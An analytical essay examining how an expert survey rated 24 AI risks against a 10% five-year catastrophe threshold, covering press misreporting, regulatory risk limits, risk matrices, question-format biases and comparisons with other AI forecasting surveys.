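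The large standard deviations also show how much the experts disagreed. For false information, the standard deviation is about 20 points, well above the mean of 12.8%. Since nobody can answer below zero, at least one expert must have given a probability of around 40% or more, while many others must have been below the mean. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the experts "diverge sharply" on how likely catastrophic outcomes are. They set a formal test of consensus for other parts of the survey, such as who is responsible for each risk, but not for these probabilities. Fewer than 18 of the risks probably have a median above 10%.

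### The paper's caveats and its conclusions

In a footnote, Saeri and colleagues call 10% "a descriptive reference level" for comparing the risks, "not an objective threshold", and add that small changes in the definitions could move some risks across it. But in their discussion they write that "many" risk governance frameworks ("most" in the conclusion) would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe in five years as "intolerable" and would probably require action to reduce it. They cite two dam safety documents, from the US Bureau of Reclamation and the Army Corps of Engineers.

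The footnote and the discussion are compatible if the argument is that the risks are larger than such frameworks allow, provided the panel is roughly right. The researchers omit this condition when they conclude that the size of the risks calls for significantly more action. They have limited evidence that the panel is roughly right. They report that its estimates agree with those on forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude", which would allow a 10% estimate to correspond to a true chance of 1%. Whether dam-safety limits are a suitable comparison for AI is a separate question.

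According to another footnote, readers should not use the 18 figures to conclude that at least one catastrophe is likely. The panel did not estimate that chance, and the outcomes are probably correlated. If each of 18 risks had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% (1 − 0.9^18) if the risks were independent and 10% if they all described the same event.

The categories overlap so much that the calculation treating them as independent is badly misleading. An AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. Competitive dynamics is more a cause of other risks than a separate kind of disaster. Peter Slattery, one of the researchers, told Burnham in *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts* that it is "an instrumental risk that creates other risks". If a company racing its rivals released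 an unsafe model and attackers used it to shut down power across a continent, that catastrophe could count towards all three categories.

### Press coverage and use by companies

MIT's press release, which GlobeNewswire (2026) carried on 3 June, kept the warning that the probabilities "should not be aggregated into a single overall figure". Two days later, the University of Queensland (2026) quoted Michael Noetel, another of the researchers, as saying that the experts saw at least a 10% probability of catastrophic outcomes from AI. Taken literally, this follows from the results, since the chance of catastrophe from AI as a whole cannot be lower than the 21.5% estimated for dangerous capabilities alone. But a reader would naturally take 10% as the panel's overall estimate, and the experts were never asked for one.

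The MIT release omitted the description of 10% as a reference level. One of its headings described the risks as "far above standard tolerability thresholds", and Neil Thompson, the director of MIT FutureTech, called the findings "a call to arms". On the project's website, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* attributes the "intolerable" verdict to "most established" frameworks and omits the paper's "likely" before the mandatory action. IDM kept the more cautious "many" rather than "most established".

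PPC Land gave the survey's figures the most weight. It described 10% as the "intolerable threshold" at which US dam-safety rules make mitigation a legal requirement, and called the estimates "calibrated expert beliefs", although Saeri and colleagues had written that they were not calibrated to real-world frequencies. It also wrongly named fraud and scams as the experts' top concern, which was weapons and cyberattacks. It did tell readers that the intervals are wide and that the panel may be unusually alarmed. TechTarget wrote that the survey "puts hard numbers behind a warning", which gives the figures more weight than the paper's footnotes do.

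Some reports confused the average probability with the share of experts. The headline of International Business Times' *Scientists Were Asked About Top AI-Related Risks* (2026) continued with "One In Five Think It Could Develop Dangerous Capabilities". A mean of 21.5% could come from a panel in which about a fifth were certain of catastrophe and the rest gave it no chance, but it could also come from one in which everyone answered 21.5% and so thought a catastrophe possible. The project's own dashboard, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Delphi findings*, has a similar error in a caption that describes the bars for each risk as "the percentage who chose Catastrophic", although the experts spread their points across levels rather than choosing one.

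Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* mistook the five highest severity scores for the five highest probabilities. It also reported that the chances stayed above 10% with mitigation, which is wrong for competitive dynamics and false information. Its opening sentence describes harm "that could kill millions", though the estimate also covers financial and political catastrophes. NDTV Profit's *AI Could Create Catastrophic Risks By 2030* repeated the five means without their intervals. In the interview with Burnham, Slattery cautioned, "We're not saying these things are definitely going to happen", but a probability of 21.5% already implies that. Most of the coverage didn't mention that the probability itself could be far off.

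Companies have also begun to use the rating. Airia, which sells AI governance products, tells readers that 18 of the 24 risks "breach 'intolerable' risk thresholds today" and that corporate programmes must therefore go beyond technical controls. The rating is a five-year forecast, but Airia presents it as a description of the present, and it has a commercial interest in that reading.

According to GlobeNewswire, the researchers plan to use the results to assess AI developers and other large firms, analysing their public documents to see whether each firm's response is proportionate to the experts' concern. The five highest severity scores are too close together to justify penalising a firm for prioritising, say, power centralization over competitive dynamics. Judging whether a firm does enough about either risk would require more confidence in the probabilities.

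## How policy thresholds are set and what they are compared with

Saeri and colleagues used 10% as a reference level for comparing AI risks and did no cost-benefit analysis, so their survey doesn't justify acting at 10% instead of 1% or 30%. Policymakers could justify a threshold by calculating the probability at which a safety measure becomes worth its cost, or by borrowing a limit that regulators already apply to another danger. The researchers took the second approach when they wrote that many frameworks would treat 10% as "intolerable".

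### Deriving a threshold from costs

Suppose a measure costs *C* and would reduce the chance of a loss *L* by a fraction *r*. If the chance is *p* without the measure, the measure prevents an average loss of *p* × *r* × *L*. That is more than it costs when

*p* > *C* / (*rL*)

If a government can spend $5 billion to reduce the chance of a catastrophe by a fifth, the spending is worth its cost when the probability of the catastrophe is above a threshold that depends on the size of the loss. For a financial loss of $100 billion, the threshold is 5 / (0.2 × 100), or 25%. For a million deaths, with each life valued at $10 million, the loss is $10 trillion and the threshold is 0.25%. Both outcomes are at the lower edge of "catastrophic" in the AI survey, so a single category contains risks whose thresholds differ by a factor of 100. At a 10% probability, the measure would prevent an average of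 $2 billion in financial losses, less than half its cost, or deaths valued at $200 billion, 40 times its cost.

The survey's figures for mitigation have the same ambiguity. The panel expected pragmatic measures to cut the chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities by 9.5 percentage points. Those measures would be worth up to $9.5 billion if every such catastrophe caused a $100 billion loss, and up to $950 billion if every one killed a million people. The survey had no question about the measures' cost.

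The threshold also depends on how well the measure works. If the $5 billion measure removed only 2% of the risk, both thresholds would rise tenfold, to 2.5% for deaths and 250% for the financial loss. A threshold of 250% means that the measure would not be worth buying even if the financial loss were certain.

*C* should include any benefits that the measure prevents, such as a medical discovery that comes later because a company delayed a model. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes how maritime regulators accounted for benefits. They used company revenues in aviation, which has good statistics and an excellent safety record, to estimate how much benefit society gets for each expected death, then applied the same ratio to shipping. Koessler and colleagues doubt that this would work for AI, because many of its benefits, such as scientific advances,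 may not appear in company revenue. Some harms are also hard to value in dollars, including global democratic collapse, which is part of the survey's catastrophic level and has no accepted dollar value.

Many regulators combine costs with fixed limits. They forbid an activity if its risk is above an upper limit, whatever it would cost to make it safer, and require no further safety measures if the risk is below a lower limit. Between the two, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means adding safety measures until the cost of the next one is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. If a cost had to exceed three times the benefit to be grossly disproportionate, the threshold for the $100 billion loss would fall from 25% to about 8%, and a 10% risk would be enough to require the measure.

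### Limits for reactors, aircraft and transport

Few regulators seem to have derived their limits from costs. Koessler and colleagues found that most had apparently copied them from other industries or countries. They also found that many use the same limit for an individual's risk of death, one in a million a year. Limits for accidents that kill many people vary much more. The table gives four limits that Koessler and colleagues cite, along with a common benchmark for reactor core damage, in which the fuel overheats and can melt.

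| Activity | Event | Unacceptable above | Acceptable below | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Core damage | 1 in 10,000 | – | One reactor for a year |
| Nuclear power, UK | Death of a member of the public | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million | One plant for a year |
| Aviation, US | Failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing | 1 in a billion | – | One flight-hour |
| Transport of dangerous substances, UK | 1,000 deaths | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million | One year |
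| Fixed installations and tunnels, Switzerland | 1,000 deaths | 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 billion | One year |

For 1,000 deaths, the Swiss limits are 100,000 times stricter than the British ones. The two sets of rules cover different activities, and part of the gap may reflect how much each one includes. Even so, anyone citing what "established frameworks" allow needs to name the framework.

How strict a threshold is depends on its unit as well as its number. The one-in-a-billion limit applies to a single hour of flight, so a fleet that flew 100 million hours a year exactly at the limit would have one such failure every ten years on average, and a 39% chance of at least one in five years.

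A limit also has to fit the range of accidents it covers. US regulators once had separate limits for three dangers from a rocket launch (explosive debris, toxic gas and blast), each set at 30 in a million. They later replaced these with a combined limit of 100 in a million, which left the total about the same. Koessler and colleagues point out that the more narrowly a regulator defines each risk, the stricter each limit needs to be. The AI survey has 24 categories. If society were willing to accept a 10% chance of catastrophe from AI as a whole, and the categories were independent and equally dangerous, the limit for each would be about 0.4%. Using 10% for each category allows far more total risk, unless the categories overlap almost completely.

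### The UK National Risk Register

Governments also rate dangers that no single operator controls. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026*, published on 14 July 2026, is the public version of an internal assessment of the most serious risks to the country. For each of its 95 entries, officials describe a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version of the risk after excluding highly unlikely extremes. They then score the scenario from 1 to 5 for likelihood and for impact.

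According to *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), the likelihood bands are below 0.2%, 0.2–1%, 1–5%, 5–25% and above 25%. The impact score covers seven kinds of harm, including harm to human welfare, essential services and the economy, and the most severe consequences determine the score. The probability is for the scenario itself. In the online 2023 edition, the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessments* page defines it as the chance of the scenario occurring at least once in the assessment period.

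That period is five years for accidents and natural hazards but two years for malicious acts, because malicious threats can change faster. The same score can therefore represent different annual risks. A steady risk of 2.1% a year amounts to 10% over five years and about 4% over two, so it would score 4 for likelihood as an accident but 3 as an attack. A reader would have to convert the AI survey's five-year figure for cyberattacks to a two-year figure before placing it on the British scale.

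An entry's position on the grid doesn't show how confident officials are in it. The guide describes scales for likelihood and impact but none for confidence, although panels of experts from inside and outside government challenge the assessments. British intelligence analysts use one scale for probability and a separate rating for the soundness of the judgment, according to *Explaining uncertainty in UK intelligence assessment*, a government guide. On that probability scale, roughly 10–20% is "highly unlikely", but in the risk register 5–25% is "high", so the same government could give a 10% chance of catastrophe either label.

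No entry in the register corresponds to any of the survey's 24 ratings. Officials classify the evolving impact of AI as a chronic risk, which does damage gradually over many years, and assess it by a separate method. They also have to show how AI worsens sudden emergencies, for example by making cyberattacks faster and easier to launch.

### Is a 10% chance over five years intolerable?

Such a risk, at about 2.1% a year, is about 210 times the core-damage benchmark of 1 in 10,000. This seems to support the MIT AI Risk Initiative's claim about "most established" frameworks.

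But the nuclear benchmark applies to one reactor, while the survey's figure covers every AI system in the world. If each of the roughly 400 power reactors were exactly at the limit, the chance of core damage in at least one would be about 4% a year, or 18% over five years, almost twice the survey's 10%. The same problem applies to the dam-safety documents that Saeri and colleagues cite, because engineers use such guidelines to judge one dam at a time.

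The harms also differ, which supports the researchers' case. Core damage usually falls short of what the survey counts as a catastrophe. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania melted much of a reactor's core, but the containment building held nearly all the radioactive material. Because core damage is partly a warning sign, regulators can allow it to be more frequent than a disaster that kills a million people.

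A closer comparison is the British limit on mass deaths from transporting dangerous substances, under which a yearly chance above 1 in 10,000 of killing 1,000 people is unacceptable. A 2.1% yearly chance of killing a million people would be 210 times as likely and a thousand times as deadly. Even if the panel's estimate were ten times too high, the risk would still be 20 times the limit, since a 1% chance over five years is 0.2% a year. Unlike with reactors, adding up the risks of many activities does not make the two comparable. A country would need about 200 separate activities, all at the British limit, to reach 2.1% a year, and each disaster would still kill 1,000 people rather than a million.

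This argument works only for deaths. None of the limits in the table covers financial loss, and Hurricanes Katrina, Harvey and Ian each caused more than $100 billion in damage, so losses of that size are not unthinkable. The survey's probabilities combine deaths, financial loss and political collapse, so it is impossible to tell from them how many of the 18 risks would exceed a limit on deaths alone.

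Industrial limits also come with a method for checking whether a facility meets them. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) explains that nuclear analysts work backwards from an accident to its possible causes and forwards from a first failure to its possible outcomes. They calculate the risk using failure rates for parts such as pumps and valves. If the result is above the limit, the operator can find the weak part and replace it, and the regulator can check the new calculation. The average of a panel's opinions isn't calculated from parts that can be replaced and rechecked, so a reactor limit applied to it lacks the procedure that made the limit useful.

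The UK register is a counterexample to the claim about "most" frameworks. It gives a future pandemic a catastrophic impact score and a likelihood of 5–25% over five years, a band that includes 10%, and the government responds by holding stockpiles and planning for staff absences. Regulators who license an activity can declare its risk intolerable because someone can suspend the activity, whereas emergency planners have to prepare for risks that nobody can suspend, such as a pandemic. AI poses some risks of each kind. A regulator could stop one company from releasing a model, but no regulator controls competition between countries or the use of models that anyone can already download.

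An AI risk with anything close to a 10% chance of killing a million people within five years would far exceed the limits regulators set for accidents with many deaths. But the rules the researchers cite bind dam owners, so they would not require anyone to act on an AI risk.

### Thresholds and tiers for AI developers

AI companies mostly use capability thresholds, which are based on what a model can do. For example, a model might need stronger safeguards if it can help someone with little training make a biological weapon. Governments have also used compute thresholds, which are based on the amount of computation used to train a model. Capability and compute are easier to measure than the probability of harm, but they are proxies for it. A dangerous capability is less likely to cause harm if nobody with bad intentions can access the model.

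Koessler and colleagues recommend using a risk threshold to set the capability threshold. A company would first choose the highest acceptable probability of a given harm. It would then trace how a model could contribute to that harm, estimate the level of capability at which the probability would exceed the limit, and test its models for that capability. Testers would not need to estimate a probability of catastrophe each time, but the capability threshold would still be explicitly based on one.

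Koessler and colleagues argue that setting a limit in advance makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that the risk it found is acceptable. A limit also lets the company compare risks, so that it doesn't spend heavily on reducing one while accepting a far larger one elsewhere. But a fixed limit gives the company a reason to produce a low estimate, and estimates of AI risk are uncertain enough to make that easy. They therefore conclude that risk thresholds should inform decisions without determining them. Crossing one might require a company to notify its board or run more tests.

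Where AI adds to an existing danger such as cybercrime, the limit would usually apply to the increase that AI causes. Choosing the starting point for measuring that increase is difficult. Suppose each new model is allowed to add up to two percentage points to a risk, compared with the models already on the market. Ten releases that add one point each would all pass, although together they raise the risk by ten points. Ziosi and colleagues warn that companies' shifting baselines could let risk grow unnoticed in this way.

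*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) reports on a meeting of experts at Oxford about how to sort AI systems into tiers by expected harm. It recommends numerical estimates where the evidence allows, and says cybersecurity is a good candidate because it has established methods and many reported incidents. Small attacks will also probably come before large ones, so analysts could learn from them. For risks whose error bars are "unacceptably large", the paper recommends describing a set of representative scenarios and basing the tiers on how much of each scenario has come about. If that is also impossible, it suggests basing the tiers on capabilities.

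They also want a safety buffer around each boundary, wider where measurement is less certain, so that a borderline system doesn't end up in too low a tier. This is sensible for moderate errors but doesn't work for very large ones. If the AI survey's estimates could be wrong by a factor of ten, a cautious buffer around the 10% line would start at 1%. All 24 risks are above 5% even with mitigation, so they would all go into the top tier and the rating would no longer distinguish between them. For estimates this uncertain, the memo's advice would be to use scenarios.

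Specialists broadly share this caution. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, asked 166 experts in autumn 2024 how far they agreed with 98 statements, on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Some of the results for risk thresholds were:

| Statement | Mean agreement |
|---|---|
| If a system exceeds a risk threshold, the company should examine it further before release | 1.49 |
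| Companies may play down risks to stay below a threshold | 1.44 |
| Reliable methods for estimating risk are lacking | 1.23 |
| Risk thresholds should inform decisions about release | 1.22 |
| Different harms should have different risk thresholds | 1.22 |
| Exceeding a risk threshold should lead to a strict rule, such as a ban on release | 0.00 |
| There should be a single threshold for unacceptable risk | −0.67 |

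The experts agreed that different harms need different thresholds, which fits the cost calculation, where the thresholds for deaths and financial losses were a hundredfold apart. They had no clear favourite among the ways to set a threshold. Expert opinion scored 0.63, limits from other industries 0.61 and cost-benefit analysis 0.59. They tended to agree, at 0.82, that limits from other industries may not apply to AI. Schuett and colleagues did not ask whether thresholds were a good idea, and they acknowledge that the questionnaire may have implied they were.

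AI companies have not adopted thresholds of this kind. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, reviewed the safety policies of 12 developers and found none that expressed the risk it would accept as a combination of probability and severity. Some state only the severity (*x* in the general rule) and give no probability (*p*). For example, OpenAI defined severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, and xAI set its threshold for misuse at more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. Without a probability, an outsider can't tell whether OpenAI would accept a 0.1% chance of severe harm or a 10% one.

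The omission has begun to matter in law. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own published framework, although what counts as a violation is still unclear. If the framework states no probability, the developer can hardly violate it by exceeding one. In the European Union, developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing its Code of Practice for general-purpose models. According to Ziosi and colleagues, the Code allows a developer to express a risk in numbers or words, as a score, a matrix, a probability distribution or another adequate format. One of its examples combines a range of probabilities with a range of damage in euros, but uses the letters X and Y in place of figures. Another is "probability: unlikely" and "impact: high".

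### What bands leave out

The second example is a cell in a risk matrix, a grid with bands of likelihood along one side and bands of severity along the other. The UK register uses the same format. Matrices are easy to read, and people can fill them in without giving an exact number they don't believe in. Ziosi and colleagues warn that risk scores can give a false sense of precision, and cite the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox, who published the best-known critique of risk matrices in 2008.

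Cox argued that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously rank fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of risks. One reason is that very different risks can share a cell, such as a 6% and a 24% chance of the same harm in the British scheme. A matrix can also rank two risks in the wrong order. For example, a matrix could combine the British likelihood bands with the AI survey's "severe" band for financial loss, which runs from $100 million to $10 billion. A 24% chance of losing $9 billion has an expected loss of about $2.2 billion, while a 26% chance of losing $200 million has an expected loss of $52 million, about 40 times less. The matrix would rank the second risk higher, because both losses are "severe" and the 26% chance is just inside the top likelihood band.

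Cox showed that the errors can become systematic when common risks are mild and rare ones are severe. For example, likelihood and severity might each be scored from 0 to 1, with a dividing line at 0.5. A risk is "low" if it is below the line on both scales and "medium" if it is above the line on one. Suppose the two scores always add up to 0.75. A risk with a likelihood of 0.4 and a severity of 0.35 is "low", and the product of its scores is 0.14. A risk with a likelihood of 0.7 and a severity of 0.05 is "medium", although its product is only 0.035. Every "medium" risk in this group has a smaller product than every "low" one, so an official who dealt with the "medium" risks first would do worse than one who chose at random. AI risks may roughly fit this pattern, with toxic content and scams at the common end and weapons at the rare end.

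A single threshold such as 10% is the simplest risk matrix, with one dividing line on each scale, and it has the same faults. More bands would help only if the estimates were accurate enough to place a risk in the right band. If a 10% estimate could be off by a factor of ten in either direction, the true figure could be anywhere from 1% to near certainty, which covers the top three of the UK register's five likelihood bands.

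## How question format and choice of experts change a rating

An expert's answer depends on how the question is asked as well as on what she believes. Changing the answer options, the definition of harm or the way the panel is recruited could move a risk across the 10% threshold even if no expert changed her mind about AI.

### Five boxes and the pull towards 20%

When a form asks people to divide 100% among *n* possible outcomes, an even split of 1/*n* each is a natural starting point for someone who knows nothing about the subject. *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (Fox and Clemen, 2005) showed that people's answers lean towards the even split, whichever outcomes the organiser lists, an effect called partition dependence. Fox and Clemen suspect that people start with equal probabilities and adjust them too little for what they know.

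A 1978 experiment shows how much the options listed in a question can change people's estimates. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein asked people how often various faults would explain a car's failure to start. One group saw six named causes and a box for "all other problems", to which they assigned 8% of failures. Another group saw the same list without three of the named causes, to which the first group had assigned 39% in total. The second group should therefore have assigned about 47% to "all other problems", but they assigned only 14%.

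One explanation for the effect is that people forget whatever a list leaves out. Fox and Clemen argued that forgetting cannot explain the whole effect. They found the effect in five studies, for ranges of a quantity as well as for separate events. It was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but even leading experts in decision analysis showed it.

A question's wording can have the same effect even without boxes. Craig Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich studied this in 2003 with questions about next week's weather. People tend to start near 50% when asked whether Sunday will be hotter than every other day, because they think of two possibilities, yes and no, but if the question is which day will be hottest, they think of seven and start near 14%. *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty* reports a mostly successful replication of the 2003 experiments, though the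 effects were weaker and two of the tests gave no consistent support. Asking for a range instead of a single figure doesn't remove the problem, since *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* found the same bias in people's lower and upper estimates.

The AI survey asked respondents to divide 100 points among five levels of harm, which also resembles dividing money among options. Fox, Ratner and Lieb (2005), in *How subjective grouping of options influences choice and allocation*, found partition dependence when people divided money too, and it was again weaker among those with relevant experience.

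*Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* models a judged probability as a mixture of a person's support for the event and a prior belief that all the listed events are equally likely. If *w* is the weight she gives to the even split, then

reported probability = *w* × 1/*n* + (1 − *w*) × belief

The AI survey had five levels, so an even split gives each 20%. An expert who believes the chance of catastrophe is 1%, but gives half weight to the even split, reports 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 1% = 10.5%, which is above the threshold and more than ten times the chance she believes.

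The formula can also be used to work back from the experts' answers to their beliefs. The table shows what the panel's average belief would have been if every expert had given the even split a weight of 25% or 50%.

| Risk | Reported mean | Belief if *w* = 25% | Belief if *w* = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 22.0% | 23.0% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 21.3% | 22.0% |
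| Power centralization | 18.0% | 17.3% | 16.0% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 15.5% | 13.2% |
| Governance failure | 14% | 12% | 8% |
| False information | 12.8% | 10.4% | 5.6% |
| A risk exactly at the threshold | 10% | 6.7% | 0% |

A pull towards 20% cannot explain the two highest ratings, because it would have lowered them. It matters much more for risks near the threshold. If experts gave the even split half the weight, every risk with a reported mean below 15% would drop out of the group of 18. The first four risks in the table would stay, along with misalignment and environmental harm at about 17%. The finding that all 24 risks remain above 5% with mitigation is weaker still, because experts who believed that catastrophe was impossible would report 5% if they gave the even split only a quarter of the weight.

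Saeri and colleagues also found that severity scores cluster around "substantial", the middle level. An even split across the levels produces that score, but so would a belief that substantial harm is the most likely outcome.

Some experts didn't split their probability evenly across the five harm levels. One who rated discrimination gave 70% to substantial harm and 30% to severe harm, which left nothing for catastrophe. Another, who rated disinformation, gave 0.1% to each of the two lowest levels because people had already died. These are selected comments, so they don't show how many other experts stayed close to 20% per level. Partition dependence may have caused the high ratings, but nobody has demonstrated it, because every expert used the same five levels.

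### A test with different forms

The organisers could find out whether the number of levels affects the ratings by assigning experts at random to different forms. One group would divide its points between two levels, "catastrophic" and "anything less". A second would use the existing five levels, and a third would use ten, with the four lower levels redivided into nine. The definition of catastrophe would stay the same. If the form has no effect, the three groups should give catastrophe about the same probability. If experts believe the probability is 1% but report the average of that and an even split across the levels, they will report 25.5% with two levels, 10.5% with five and 5.5% with ten.

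The test has to take place in the first round, before experts see one another's answers, and it needs enough experts to detect a difference. If answers have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, as they did for false information, and 60 experts use each form, the difference between two groups' averages has a standard error of about 3.7 points. A 20-point gap between the two-box and ten-box forms would be easy to detect. The five-point gap between the five-box and ten-box forms could easily be missed for a single risk, so the organisers would have to combine results across several risks. Dividing the gap between the two-box and ten-box forms by 0.4 would give an estimate of *w*.

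### Which harms count

The form's definitions affect a rating as much as its boxes do. In its financial column, MIT FutureTech's *Severity likelihood heatmap* defines the catastrophic level as "Economic collapse to global economic collapse ($100B-10T+)". The words describe a very different event from the $100 billion lower bound, which is less than 0.1% of the world's annual output of more than $100 trillion. An expert who went by the words would have given catastrophe far fewer points than one who went by that number.

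The columns are also mismatched below the catastrophic level. A privacy breach affecting more than a million people is "severe", the same level as several hundred thousand deaths and one level above an accident that kills 99. Breaches of that size happen every year. Experts had to use the highest level that applied, so their answers could depend on which column they thought of first.

The gap in the financial scale between $10 billion and $100 billion can also change the probability an expert reports. Suppose she thinks there is a 30% chance of a loss inside the gap and a 5% chance of a larger one. The form has no category for the loss inside the gap. If she counts it as "severe", she reports a 5% chance of catastrophe, and if she counts it as a catastrophe, she reports 35%.

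Forecasts of cybercrime losses fall in this range. In the summer of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reported experts' median forecasts of the losses that victims would report to the FBI in 2031: $46 billion if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. Both figures are within the range if an expert counts a single year's losses, but cumulative losses would pass $100 billion in about 2029 even if progress is slow.

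Those losses come from all cybercrime, so raters have to decide how much of the harm to attribute to AI. Some panel members in the AI survey seem to have attributed a great deal to it. One who rated false information cited scams costing Australians about $10 billion a year and the worldwide cost of misinformation during the Covid pandemic. But scams had their own category in the survey, and much of the pandemic misinformation came from people. Another, rating the loss of a shared sense of reality, saw no realistic way to stay below the catastrophic thresholds and pointed to the war in Ukraine, trade wars and deaths during the pandemic. AI did not start any of these, though it may have made some of them worse.

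A few such answers can change a rating. Suppose three of the 71 experts who rated false information answered 100% because they counted harm that was already happening. Without those three answers, the mean would fall from 12.8% to 9.0%, and the risk would no longer be in the group of 18. The published interval is wide enough to allow for three such answers, but we can't tell from it whether experts gave them.

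The form also had no instruction on whether gains should offset losses. A panel member who rated unequal performance asked about this, noting that some companies would gain when AI works better for some groups than for others.

Vasco Grilo, commenting on Slattery's *Prioritizing Risks from AI* (2026), which announced the survey, asked how much the probabilities would change if the questions covered all sources of risk instead of AI alone. He suggested that if they barely changed, experts might be linking AI to dangers that existed anyway. The organisers could test this by asking for the probability of a harm from any cause and the probability of the same harm if AI stopped advancing, then taking the difference as AI's contribution.

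### The LEAP forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute has come closer to that design. It runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey whose organisers select the experts. It also surveys the public and superforecasters, generalists with an unusually accurate record on past questions. In a wave that ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, it asked about catastrophes from any cause and about those from AI. A catastrophe here means that more than a tenth of the world's population, or roughly 800 million people, dies within five years.

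If AI progress is rapid, the median expert gives a 15% chance of such a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and a 10% chance of one from AI. The median share of this risk that experts attribute to AI is about two-thirds with rapid progress and 30% with slow progress. Separating AI risk from other risks was still difficult. Some forecasters argued that AI is becoming so closely tied to other dangers that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine, while others considered the non-AI dangers substantial.

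LEAP also asked about a much smaller disaster, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. The median probability for such an event by the end of 2050 was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public.

The Forecasting Research Institute adds that, if such an event occurs, both experts and superforecasters give a 50% chance that it will come by 2035. The next sentence gives a one-in-four chance "of such an event happening by 2031" without repeating the condition, which almost certainly still applies. Both groups gave the same timing figures although their overall probabilities differ, which makes sense if each group assumed the event would happen. If the 25% were unconditional, the experts' risk would reach 25% by 2031 but only 31% (half of 62%) by 2035, an odd slowdown. If it is conditional, the chance by 2031 is about 16% for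 experts (0.25 × 62%) and 17.5% for superforecasters. These figures are approximate because multiplying two medians doesn't give an exact median.

The AI survey's panel put the chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities alone at 21.5% by 2030. That is higher than LEAP's 16%, although the AI survey required more than a million deaths where LEAP required 50. Several differences could explain the clash:

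| | AI survey | LEAP | Which figure this would raise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths required | More than 1 million | At least 50 | LEAP |
| Other harm that counts | $100 billion in losses, and seven kinds of non-financial harm | $100 billion in damage | AI survey |
| What has to happen | Harm over five years | An AI-driven event | AI survey |
| End of period | 2030 | 2031 | LEAP |
| Average | Mean | Median | AI survey, if a few answers are very high |
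| Answer form | Points divided among five levels | A probability and a date | AI survey, if partition dependence is strong |
| Policies assumed | No new measures against AI risks | No such condition | AI survey |
| Panel | AI risk specialists, some self-nominated | Experts the organisers selected | AI survey, if volunteers are more worried |

Using the median instead of the mean could be enough to change a rating. The answers for dangerous capabilities varied so widely that their median was probably much lower than their mean. Another large difference is that the AI survey counts accumulated harm, while LEAP counts only events. Years of fraud could pass $100 billion without any event that LEAP would count. Axios described the AI survey's catastrophic outcome as "an event", which makes the two surveys look more alike than they are.

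The LEAP results also show how strongly the size of the harm affects a rating. The median expert gives AI a 0.08% chance of causing a catastrophe that kills 10% of humanity by 2030 if progress is slow, and a 1% chance if it is rapid. A million deaths lies between that catastrophe and the 50-death event in size, so a consistent expert must give it a probability between those of the other two. For LEAP's experts, those probabilities are about 1% or less and 16%. A threshold of 10% falls between them, so the LEAP results cannot confirm or refute the high rating for a million deaths.

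LEAP's forecast for democracy is harder to reconcile with the AI survey. If AI progress is rapid, LEAP's median expert expects about a 25% chance that at least two of the eight largest economies that are now democracies will become authoritarian by 2040, and a 5% chance that at least three will. The AI survey's panel put the chance of catastrophe from power centralization by 2030 at 18%. The survey's benchmark for catastrophic harm to democracy was global collapse or lasting authoritarian rule, but some of the 18% may reflect other kinds of harm.

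Experts also disagree about AI outside the MIT survey. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that roughly half the variation comes from differences between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. At Yucca Mountain, differences between experts accounted for only a third of the variation.

In an early LEAP question, forecasters predicted how the panel would later judge the pace of AI progress, but the Forecasting Research Institute presented their answers as probabilities of each pace. A prediction that 28% of a future panel will choose "slow" is not the same as a 28% chance of slow progress. According to a comment on its *Introducing LEAP*, the institute revised its report after critics pointed this out.

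### Wording in surveys of AI researchers

The research group AI Impacts has run split-sample tests on a much larger scale. Its 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers randomly assigned respondents one of three versions of a question about human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that the median answer to each version was either 5% or 10%. The version about humans losing control of AI systems got 10%, while the version about AI advances causing extinction for any reason got 5%. The first event is narrower than the second, so its probability cannot be higher. Respondents may have rated it higher because the narrower question brought a specific story to mind.

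The wording of a question can decide a rating that uses a 10% threshold. *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity* (Felton, 2024) reports that between 41.2% and 51.4% of respondents gave a probability above 10%, depending on the wording. If a risk is rated "high" when most experts give a probability above 10%, the wording that yielded 51.4% would produce a high rating, but the one that yielded 41.2% would not. Felton calls the 5% figure a mean, but AI Impacts reports it as a median.

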